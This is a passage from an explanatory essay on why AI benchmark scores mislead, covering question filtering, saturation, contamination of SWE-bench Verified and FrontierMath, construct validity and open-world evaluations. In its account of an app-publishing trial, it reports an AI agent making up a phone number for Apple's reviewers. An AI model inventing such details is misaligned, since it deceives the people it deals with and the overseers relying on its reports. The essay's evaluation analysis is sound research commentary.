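If we use the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty, the three agents have about the same capability, and the last is the most general. That agent would be the best choice for routine one-hour jobs that nobody will check. The first agent would be better for a 16-hour problem where a rare success is valuable and easy to recognise. The 50% horizon can't distinguish the agents, but the 80% horizon, which METR also publishes, can.

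The result depends on how we measure difficulty. GPT-5 always passed some tasks that take humans around two hours and always failed others, so human time doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard for it. A measure that included the missing factor would separate its successes from its failures more cleanly, and the same agent would count as more general.

An index can hide differences between subjects in the same way. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham, who analysed nearly the same data and found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is close to general capability, and the other, which Burnham calls "Claudiness",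 combines strong coding with weak vision and maths.

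## Why benchmark trends mislead over time

Capability indices use data from benchmarks, and most benchmarks don't last long. Builders often pick questions that current models fail. Scores then climb for a year or two, and once the best models get almost everything right, people switch to a harder test. A chart of the scores reflects both this cycle and any change in the models.

### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

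Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions and tries them on the best model available, which solves 600. Those 600 can't show whether a later model is better, so the team drops them and publishes the other 400 as a benchmark. The model scores near 0% on the benchmark, although it solved 60% of the questions the team wrote.

A year later, a new model solves the same 600 questions and 200 of the 400. The benchmark score has risen by 50 points, while the score on the full pool has gone from 60% to 80%. In general, if the old model solves a share $q$ of the pool, and the new one solves all of those and reaches a share $q'$, the new model's benchmark score is

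$$\frac{q'-q}{1-q}.$$

With $q = 0.6$, each extra point on the pool adds 2.5 points on the benchmark. With $q = 0.9$, it adds 10.

The filter also lowers the score of the model used for filtering more than it lowers other models' scores. Suppose a rival also solves 600 of the 1,000 questions, but only 450 of those are ones the team's model solved. The rival then solves 150 of the 400 published questions and starts at 37.5%, despite being no better overall.

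Luck can also raise a score. Suppose the first model always solves 500 of the questions, never solves 300, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 200. It solves about 600 on its first run, and the 400 it fails include about 100 on which it was unlucky. When it takes the finished benchmark of those 400 questions, it gets about 50 right and scores 12.5%, without having improved.

Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong for 50 of the 1,000 questions, the model will be marked wrong on nearly all of them. Unless reviewers catch them, these questions go from 5% of the pool to about 12.5% of the benchmark.

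### Humanity's Last Exam

A well-known benchmark built this way is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, with $500,000 in prizes on offer. Before submitting a question, they had to test it on leading models, six for text questions and four for questions with an image. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could qualify even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

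Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models to human reviewers. A contributor could change a question and try again, so the attempts weren't all separate questions. The share of the original pool that the models could solve is therefore unknown, and may not be 80%.

Four of the models used in the filter then took the finished exam. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design and attribute the few correct answers to randomness in the models' output. They warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text questions, and some of its lead over o1 may come from not having been part of the filter.

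At the time, the best models scored over 90% on MMLU, an older exam that also covers many academic subjects, while models of the same generation scored near the bottom of the scale on the newer exam.

Scores have since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 61.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 59.1%. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The newer models can clearly answer many questions that the old ones could not. But the benchmark's builders had removed the questions that the old models could answer, so the rise doesn't mean that AI went from answering 8% of expert academic questions to answering 61%.

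The highest achievable score is also uncertain. In an audit before the release, experts disagreed with the official answer to an estimated 15.4% of the public questions. Some disputed answers may still be right, but if all of them were wrong, a perfect system would score about 85%, and Opus 5.5's score would be nearly three quarters of that.

### Steady progress, uneven scores

Even if models improved at a perfectly steady pace, their scores on a benchmark wouldn't. Take the logistic curve that Ho and colleagues use for their index, with a slope of 1. Suppose the best model starts 4 units below a benchmark's difficulty and gains 1 unit every year:

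| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

The score rises by 3 points in the first year, 23 in the fourth and 3 in the last. Someone who looked only at the beginning would think AI was making no progress, and someone who looked only at the end would think it had stopped improving.

The flat stretch at the top is *saturation*, which means the best systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) find broad agreement among researchers that benchmarks are saturating fast, and list five popular ones that got successors within two years, including SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and METR's time-horizon tests.

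Whether a benchmark is saturated can depend on the harness. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%, but it scores only 62.7% with the Standard harness, so a better model could still score much higher there.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months

Tier 4 of FrontierMath went through the whole cycle very quickly. The Chinese technology site QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), puts the best score at its launch in July 2025 at about 5%. Later results show how fast it rose:

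| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Corrected | 30 of 41 | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Corrected | 36 of 41 | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 40 of 41 | 97.6% |

The GPT-5.4 Pro score comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last three scores come from OpenAI's announcement of Astra, as reprinted by the software company Vellum. The corrected set has 43 problems, but Epoch AI has published two of them and normally tests models on the other 41. According to QbitAI, Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

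The largest jump in the table, from 38% to 73%, coincides with the change of version, so changes to the problems may explain some of it. If all 19 problems that Epoch AI corrected or removed had been impossible, GPT-5.4 Pro would already have solved about 60% of the rest. Who ran the tests may also matter. Epoch says OpenAI's FrontierMath results can differ from its own because OpenAI may use a more powerful harness, more computing time or a different subset of problems. Running GPT-5.4 Pro on the corrected problems in the same harness as Astra would show how much of the increase is due to the models.

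The overall rise is still real. Astra solved 40 of 41 problems, while the best model at the launch had solved about 1 in 20. However, Tier 4 can no longer measure how much better the next model is. On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, a score of 39 out of 41 puts a model 3.0 units above the benchmark's difficulty, 40 out of 41 puts it 3.7 units above, and 41 out of 41 puts it infinitely far above. One lucky answer could therefore change the estimate more than a year of real progress would.

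### Leaks, near-copies and practice

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model really solves half of a benchmark's questions, but has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of them. Its expected score is

$$c + (1-c) \times 0.5.$$

A model that can solve half of a benchmark's questions unaided will score about 55% if it has also memorised a random 10% of the answers. If copies of the questions spread online and each new model memorises another 10%, the score rises to 60% and then 65%, with no gain in ability.

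An exact leak is the easiest kind to find, because a developer can search the training data for the text of the questions. Some benchmark builders make this easier by putting a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in every file. Outsiders rarely have the training data, but they can ask the model to recite a question or its solution. A model that does so word for word was almost certainly trained on the text, but a failure to recite it proves little, because a model may have learned from a document without being able to reproduce it.

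A search for identical text will miss near-copies of test questions, such as translations or maths problems with new numbers. Kapoor and colleagues note that test questions often reach training data as close paraphrases. One way to check for this effect is to build new items of the same kind and see whether the score drops. For example, OpenAI reports 100% for Astra on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, but only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The drop is a reason to be cautious about the 100%, but the new version may also be harder, so we can't attribute all 61 points to things the model had already seen.

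Practice on similar tasks is harder to classify. A student who works through old exam papers hasn't cheated, and may learn a lot, but the exam becomes a worse guide to what they know about the rest of the subject. Kapoor and colleagues argue that developers can train on any task precise enough for a benchmark. In much current training, a model attempts tasks that a program marks automatically. Most benchmarks work the same way, and some software is used for both.

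Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, measured the effect for coding. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 46% of the tasks come from the web framework Django. Shibaev and colleagues made three new kinds of task from Django's code: writing a missing function, finishing a half-written one, and repairing a broken one. They tested seven public models that other teams had trained on tasks like those in SWE-bench, and compared each with the model it was based on.

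If the extra training had taught these models to program better, they should also have improved at other tasks on the same code. Most showed little or no gain on those tasks or on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. Shibaev and colleagues also trained their own models on each kind of Django task and found that training on one kind didn't help with the others.

These were fairly small open models working without the tools they would have in SWE-bench, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial systems. Shibaev and colleagues accept that the commercial systems have improved at many kinds of coding. But if a model is tuned to one benchmark, a rising score may mean only that it has become better at that benchmark.

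### SWE-bench Verified: a plateau in the test

Each task in SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, gives a model a report of a bug or missing feature from an open-source project, along with the code as it was before a programmer dealt with the report. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. To succeed, the fix must pass the tests that failed before the programmer's change and must not break any that already passed.

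Some of the tests in SWE-bench rejected good fixes, so OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 tasks. OpenAI released the resulting set of 500 tasks in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), and the set became the standard measure of AI coding ability.

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified seemed to have slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

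The most common fault was that tests required details the task never mentioned. In one case, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for extra features. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could get fairly would be 83.6%, and the best model was less than 3 points below that. Progress therefore appeared to slow at least partly because there were few tasks left that models could fairly solve.

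GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning mentions this setting and roughly which version of Django introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, trying different approaches over 15 turns. All three could recite details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini needed only a task's ID to reproduce the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 could see the solutions and could have revealed them while questioning the models, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

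The evidence that models had seen some of the tasks is convincing, because anyone can compare the recited code with the original. The effect on scores is much less certain, because OpenAI published examples without saying how many tasks each model could recite or how much its score would fall without those tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raises the possibility that OpenAI had a strategic motive for retiring the benchmark, since contamination can make rivals look better than they are. But OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified, and its own model was among those that had memorised fixes.

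### SWE-bench Pro: a leap on broken tasks

OpenAI advised other companies to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In its leak test, OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases on Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Progress in coding models looked nearly stalled on a chart of Verified scores but faster than ever on a chart of Pro scores.

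In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected these tasks and ran their tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 of them broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

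The faults can raise or lower the score. Some tests on Pro are too strict, like those on Verified, but others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named inadequate checking as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%.

If every broken task rejected good work, no model could honestly score more than about 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. Because models can pass broken tasks, a tester can't correct the trend by just subtracting those tasks, and would have to remove them and grade every model again on the rest.

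### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious way to prevent leaks is to keep the questions secret. FrontierMath does this for nearly all its problems, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of them. In the original Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. If access had inflated the scores of OpenAI's models, they should do better on the 28. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the other 20. On the easier tiers, OpenAI has all 290 problems but the solutions to only 237. There, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

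Epoch AI had found the same pattern with GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that Epoch kept back. These results are evidence against a large leak, but each of the 20 problems is worth 5 percentage points, so a small leak would be impossible to detect.

When benchmark questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems before the 2026 revision. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to its maker's servers, so the questions become less secret with each test.

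A second remedy is to keep adding new questions and record their dates. LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests, so testers can limit a test to those that appeared after a model's training ended. Each problem stays uncontaminated only until developers train on it, although Artificial Analysis calls the benchmark "contamination-free". Phan and colleagues plan a regularly updated version of Humanity's Last Exam for similar reasons.

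New questions may be harder or easier than old ones, so a difference in scores between them may not be due to contamination alone. Suppose a model scores 70% on last spring's problems, which it may have seen, and 55% on this autumn's, which it can't have seen. An older model that has seen neither set scores 40% and 35%. The autumn problems therefore seem to be about 5 points harder, and contamination may explain the other 10 points of the newer model's 15-point drop. But this assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores equally, which may not be true.

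A program can also generate new tasks for each test. If Burden's mazes were generated this way, for example, nobody could memorise their solutions beforehand. But anyone who has the program can generate as many practice mazes as they want, so this method doesn't prevent training on similar tasks. It also works only for tasks that a program can both write and mark, which excludes most of the work people want AI to do.

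Unsolved problems, such as Epoch's Erdős set, have no answers to leak. But their solutions must be easy to check, and models may score near zero on them for a long time. Once someone publishes a proof, later models can learn it in training, so the 17 Erdős conjectures solved by late October 2026 are unsafe for testing models trained after that.

Greg Burnham argues in a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* that new benchmarks will have to give up at least one of four conveniences: being text-only, being quick to complete, being easy to grade, and testing things that human experts do better than AI.

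Kapoor and colleagues give up most of them. They propose adding a few long, realistic tasks in the outside world and studying closely what happens. In their first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The trial cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

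A developer would find it hard to train for a test like this by accident, and the result is easy to understand. But a single success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. It is also a poor basis for a trend, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. The information available online grows every year, so the same task gets easier over time.

### What survives a change of benchmark

A new version of a benchmark is a different test, even if it keeps the old name. Artificial Analysis lists both Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 harder tasks and different limits on time and computing power. A model that scores 70% on the first and 40% on the second hasn't become worse, and a trend line joining the two scores would be meaningless.

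Scores from models that have taken both an old and a new benchmark can link the two, as in a capability index. Suppose the leading model on the old benchmark scores 95% there and 20% on the new one, and a newer model scores 60% on the new one under the same rules. The newer model is then better at the new benchmark's tasks. A chain of such comparisons can show that models kept improving through several changes of benchmark, but not whether improvement sped up.

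It also helps to record when models first passed a given score on a fixed set of tasks. In July 2025, the best models failed nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4, and by September 2026 one model could solve almost all of the corrected version. This is strong evidence that models got much better at solving difficult maths problems with short, checkable answers, even if nobody can say exactly how much of the rise came from corrections to the test.

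How long a benchmark lasts is weak evidence of how fast models are improving. A test on which models first score 30% will probably saturate sooner than one on which they first score 3%, and the test's builders largely determine that first score by choosing which questions to keep. If benchmarks now saturate in one year instead of three, models may be improving faster, or builders may be choosing questions closer to what models can already do.

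Benchmark builders could remove some of this ambiguity by keeping the questions they now throw away. In the 1,000-question example, they could publish the 400 hard questions as the benchmark and also report scores on the full pool. The benchmark would still separate the best models, and readers would see that a rise from 0% to 50% on it meant a rise from 60% to 80% on all the questions the team had written.

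## How far a score carries over to other tasks

Even a benchmark with no leaked answers and no broken items tests only its own tasks, and hardly anyone cares about those particular tasks. A company that sees a high coding score wants to know whether the model can fix the company's own software. If the benchmark were a random sample of the company's coding tasks, the standard error would show how far the model's results on those tasks might differ from its score. Benchmarks are almost never sampled this way, so the company needs another reason to think the result will carry over.

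### What SWE-bench Verified measures

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Jo and Wilson compare benchmarks for general-purpose models with the simpler case of a program that detects a rare disease. People agree on what such a program is for, so it's easy to choose a suitable measure. If one person in 100 has the disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate but finds none of the sick people, so testers also count how many of them it finds. There is no such agreement on what "coding ability" or "reasoning" is for.

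SWE-bench Verified is a good example of how to check construct validity. The first step is to establish what people claim based on the score. Shibaev and colleagues trace how one such claim grew. The developers of the model Qwen3-Coder published its results on eight coding-related tests, five of which resembled SWE-bench, and summed them up as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks". Another company's blog then cited a single SWE-bench score, 67% against 54.6% for GPT-4.1, as evidence that Chinese models were winning.

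The sample is much narrower than these claims. All the tasks come from 12 Python projects, and 46% come from Django alone. The score therefore doesn't measure work in other languages or writing programs from scratch. Suppose one model solves 95% of the Django tasks and 30% of the others, while a second model solves 60% of each. Both score about 60%, but a company that doesn't use Django would probably find the second model far more useful.

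The last step is to look for evidence that the sample supports the claim. Shibaev and colleagues list several possible explanations for a high score. The model may have programming skills that transfer to other work, or it may be good only at resolving issues. Its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark's format, its training data may have included some of the tasks, or several of these may be true at once. These explanations fit the same score but predict different results on other tasks. For example, a model with transferable skills should also do well at other work on Django's code.

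Shibaev and colleagues tested this prediction in their Django experiment, and most of the specially trained models showed little or no gain on the other tasks. When they trained their own models, they put related pieces of code either all in the training data or all in the test, so that a model couldn't succeed by copying closely related code. The experiment is good evidence against treating a SWE-bench gain in small, specially trained models as a general gain. But the researchers accept that when two models are far apart overall, a large and consistent gap on a benchmark is often a reasonable sign of a difference in ability.

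They also describe SWE-bench Verified using a checklist by Bean and co-authors. Besides its heavy weight on Django, they note that the benchmark does nothing about possible contamination, and that people usually publish its scores without a margin of error or an analysis of common failures. These problems are widespread. Reynolds (2026) notes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that Bean and co-authors reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025 and documented weaknesses in construct validity across them.

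In 2021, Raji and co-authors argued against treating any benchmark, however broad, as a test of everything. In Reynolds's summary, they found that claims about broad benchmarks routinely go beyond the particular tasks used to build them. A suite with 200 kinds of task covers only those kinds, and calling it a test of general ability gives no information about the kinds its builders left out.

### Many descriptions fit the same score

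Reynolds explains the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman calls an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but the first implies that an emerald first examined after the date will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. Examining more emeralds before the date can't show which claim is right.

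Benchmark results are ambiguous in the same way, even though they involve no invented words. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of a set of legal questions, and each question comes with the documents needed to answer it. We could say that the model is good at legal reasoning, at answering legal questions from supplied documents, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the results, but they lead to different predictions about how well the model would do if it had to find the current law itself.

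Reynolds uses the term *projectibility* for whether a particular extension from observed to unobserved cases is justified. A benchmark's projectibility depends on which tasks its scores are extended to. The same score may be strong evidence of how a model would do on more questions of the same type but weak evidence of how well it would do a lawyer's daily work.

Adding tax law, family law and criminal law to the test would show whether the model knows more than one area. But if every question still came with the relevant documents, the test would give no evidence about whether the model can find the law itself. More generally, testing more subjects can rule out some narrow descriptions of a result, but it doesn't provide a rule for deciding which untested tasks the result covers.

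Reynolds describes four kinds of evidence that can support such a rule:

- results on a sample of the tasks that the tester wants to predict
- results from deliberately changing a feature that might matter, such as whether the documents are supplied
- background knowledge about which differences are likely to matter
- repeated results with new types of question, other families of models, other workplaces or later periods.

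### Two sound studies may not connect

People often try to close the gap between a benchmark and real use by combining several studies. Reynolds argues that two well-supported conclusions don't automatically support a third. In Reynolds's example, the model gets 90% on questions with supplied documents, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches a legal database. These two results aren't enough to conclude that the final memos will nearly always be right.

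But suppose that in 20% of its drafts, the application overlooks a case that courts have to follow. Neither study would have detected the problem, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers checked only the citations that were there. Both results would still be correct, even though a fifth of the final memos would have a serious defect.

Similarly, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (made-up statements) because the tools draw on trusted legal sources. Reynolds cites a 2025 study by Magesh and co-authors, which found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries.

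Two studies may fail to combine even if they cover the same systems and the same requests. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and another finds that lawyers catch 90% of all defects. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score. If review adds no new defects, the chance of a defect in a final memo is

$$P(\text{final defect} \mid B) = P(\text{draft defect} \mid B) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{draft defect}, B).$$

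The last term is the share of defects that lawyers miss in drafts from systems with that score. The second study gives only an average over all the systems, which is 10%. An extreme example shows how misleading the average can be. Suppose that the weaker system's only fault is inventing citations, which lawyers always catch, and that the stronger system's only fault is overlooking cases, which they never catch:

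| Per 100 drafts | Lower-scoring system | Higher-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 45 | 5 |
| Defects that lawyers catch | 45 | 0 |
| Defects left, using the 90% average | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Defects actually left | 0 | 5 |

The lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defects, so the 90% figure is accurate, but the combined prediction ranks the two systems in the wrong order.

Reynolds proposes auditing each step in the argument to find such gaps. For every study, the evaluator writes down what was tested, on which cases, under what conditions, with what outcome and over what period. If one study's conclusion doesn't match the next one's starting point, the evaluator needs new evidence to connect them. Even if they match, the evaluator has to check for differences like the one in the table, and for shared data that makes two studies less independent than they look.

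It's often simpler to test an application directly on the task than to infer its performance from a benchmark score. Reynolds imagines a group of employment lawyers in Ontario who want an application to draft one-page memos on two routine questions. They could sample their own requests and count the defects that remain after review. A low count would support using the application for those memos, even if nobody knew whether the underlying model was good at legal reasoning. However, the result would hold only for that version of the application, that database and that review procedure, so another firm would have to run its own test.

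Reynolds accepts that existing theories of test validity can accommodate all these assumptions, and presents the audit as a systematic way to find them. The Ontario case is hypothetical, so it illustrates the method but does not show how often an audit would catch a mistake that a careful evaluator would otherwise miss.

### Scores on different benchmarks rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is why capability indices can summarise so many tests in one number. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes two studies of these patterns. Burnell and co-authors found that three underlying factors explained much of the variation in scores, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found a single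 general factor.

These correlations are a good reason to expect that a model with high scores on many benchmarks will outscore most other models on a new, similar one. They don't show how high its score will be, because two benchmarks could rank every model in the same order even if the best model scored 90% on one and 5% on the other. GPT-5's results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index show how wide such a gap can be.

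The pattern also depends on which models researchers include. Zhou and colleagues think this is the most likely reason the two studies, only months apart, found different numbers of factors. If developers train a model for one benchmark, its score there may rise while its other scores stay the same, as happened with most of the models in the Django experiment.

### Predicting success from what an item demands

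A more direct way to extend a result is to work out what makes each item hard and compare this with what the model can do. Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe such a method, called ADeLe, in a preprint of the *Nature* paper. They rate every item on 18 scales:

- 11 for mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's beliefs
- 5 for areas of knowledge, such as natural sciences and everyday knowledge
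- 2 for other sources of difficulty, which are how unusual the item is and how long it takes to do.

Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to 5 or above, and a nineteenth measure records how hard it is to guess the answer. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. At level 3, a group of 1,000 people from the general population should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who can answer correctly, and each further level makes the group ten times as large.

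The researchers applied the scales to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They had GPT-4o rate the items because paying people to make nearly 290,000 judgments would have been very expensive. On a sample of items, its ratings correlated with the consensus of five people at between 0.75 and 0.94 on every scale.

They then tested 15 language models and estimated each one's level on each scale. A model's level on a scale is the demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B's level for natural sciences was 4.3, based on 3,785 items, of which it solved 62%. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the level-5 items, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and so its estimated ability, would stay the same. This solves part of the problem with averages that Burden described,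 because the estimate depends less on how many hard items the tester chose.

Rating the items also helps check construct validity. One benchmark, based on a civil service examination, is supposed to test logical reasoning but also requires many other abilities. Three tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account by one of the organisations involved, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

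To predict success on new items, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model, using the item ratings and that model's record of successes and failures. They measured accuracy by AUROC. Take one item that the language model solved and one that it failed. The AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the solved item the higher probability of success. A coin toss would give 0.5, and a perfect predictor would give 1. The averages below give more weight to stronger language models:

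| Information used by the predictor | New items from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Text of the item, read by a specially trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Text of the item, as average word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

A benchmark average used on its own would score 0.5, because it gives every item the same chance of success. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance. The method's probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing on average by about 1 percentage point on known tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks.

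This is good evidence that results can carry over to new items when an explicit rule extends them. The item ratings held up better than the text-based methods as the test moved further from the training data, but accuracy still fell with distance, especially for the reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on known tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

In the last row of the table, which comes from the supplement, a predictor given no information about the abilities or subjects involved still did far better than chance on known tasks. Much of a model's success on these benchmarks therefore seems to depend on whether an item is familiar, short or easy to guess.

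Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure probably corresponds to the AUROC of 0.88 that the preprint reports for GPT-4o on known tasks. If so, it isn't the share of correct predictions, and it doesn't apply to new tasks.

The preprint covers only text tasks and models from early 2025 or before. Only about 300 items could be used to measure how well models understand other minds. The strongest model, o1, solved 84% of all items, and few items were at level 5 or above, so the set would need much harder items to be informative about the models of late 2026. Zhou and colleagues plan to add harder items and extend the scales. Even with these changes, the results would be weak evidence of how a model would handle a week of work with colleagues, missing information and changing instructions, because every benchmark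 in the study consists of short questions with answers that software can grade.

### Why real work can turn out worse than the score

Kapoor and colleagues describe several reasons why a benchmark may overstate what a system can do in practice. Besides leaks and training on similar tasks, the scoring rule may reward behaviour that is harmful elsewhere. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will gain marks on a multiple-choice medical exam if wrong answers lose no marks, but a doctor would much rather know that the model was unsure.

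Real tasks are also less well defined than benchmark tasks. A project's maintainers may reject a fix that is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the code, even if it passes SWE-bench's tests. Kapoor and colleagues see a partial remedy in audits that check whether maintainers would accept SWE-bench solutions. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use human judges for a similar reason.

In research too, an agent can complete the technical work without producing something useful. For example, it might write all the code and run every experiment for an unpublished research question, but the researchers who posed the question might reject its conclusions.

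A benchmark that measured only whether the code ran would count this as a success. But a few such trials wouldn't show how often agents fail. At 95% confidence, two failures in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 84%. Researchers may also be unusually demanding when they judge work on their own questions.

### Why it can turn out better

Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent may fail a task because of a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out), a limit on how often it can use a website, or a button that its software can't press. Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks, and obstacles like these cause 15 of its 60 failures. If a person removed them, the agent might complete as many as 55. Benchmarks usually count these cases as failures because supervising hundreds of test runs is tedious.

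Budgets have the same effect. In one experiment, the researcher Nicholas Carlini had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system. The experiment cost about $20,000, so a benchmark with 100 tasks of that size would cost about $2 million per run. With a limit of a few hundred dollars per task, the agents would presumably have failed.

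Whether the low budget matters depends on what someone wants to know. A company that wants to automate routine work needs to know how often a system succeeds at a price it can afford. A government preparing for new risks may need to know the most a system can do with a large budget and some human help, because other systems may soon do the same cheaply. Kapoor and colleagues think benchmarks are poorly suited to giving such early warning.

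They propose to fill the gap with *open-world evaluations* like their iPhone app trial, in which people may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. In their survey of such trials, agents could stay on track through long coding projects but were much weaker at using a computer through its screen, where the tasks they could handle were 10 to 100 times shorter than in text.

Reading a trial's log closely also reveals behaviour that a score doesn't show. In the app trial, the agent changed its approach partway through, without being asked, to use less text, which lowered the cost considerably. But a log can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (pieces of words), so even a careful reader with automated help may miss something important. When people help an agent, it's also harder to tell how much of the success is due to the agent. Most accounts come only from the people who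 ran the trial, with little independent checking.

Open-world evaluations are also a poor way to rank models, because the results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between two agents. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers who can afford extra runs to report the success rate for a given budget alongside the best result.
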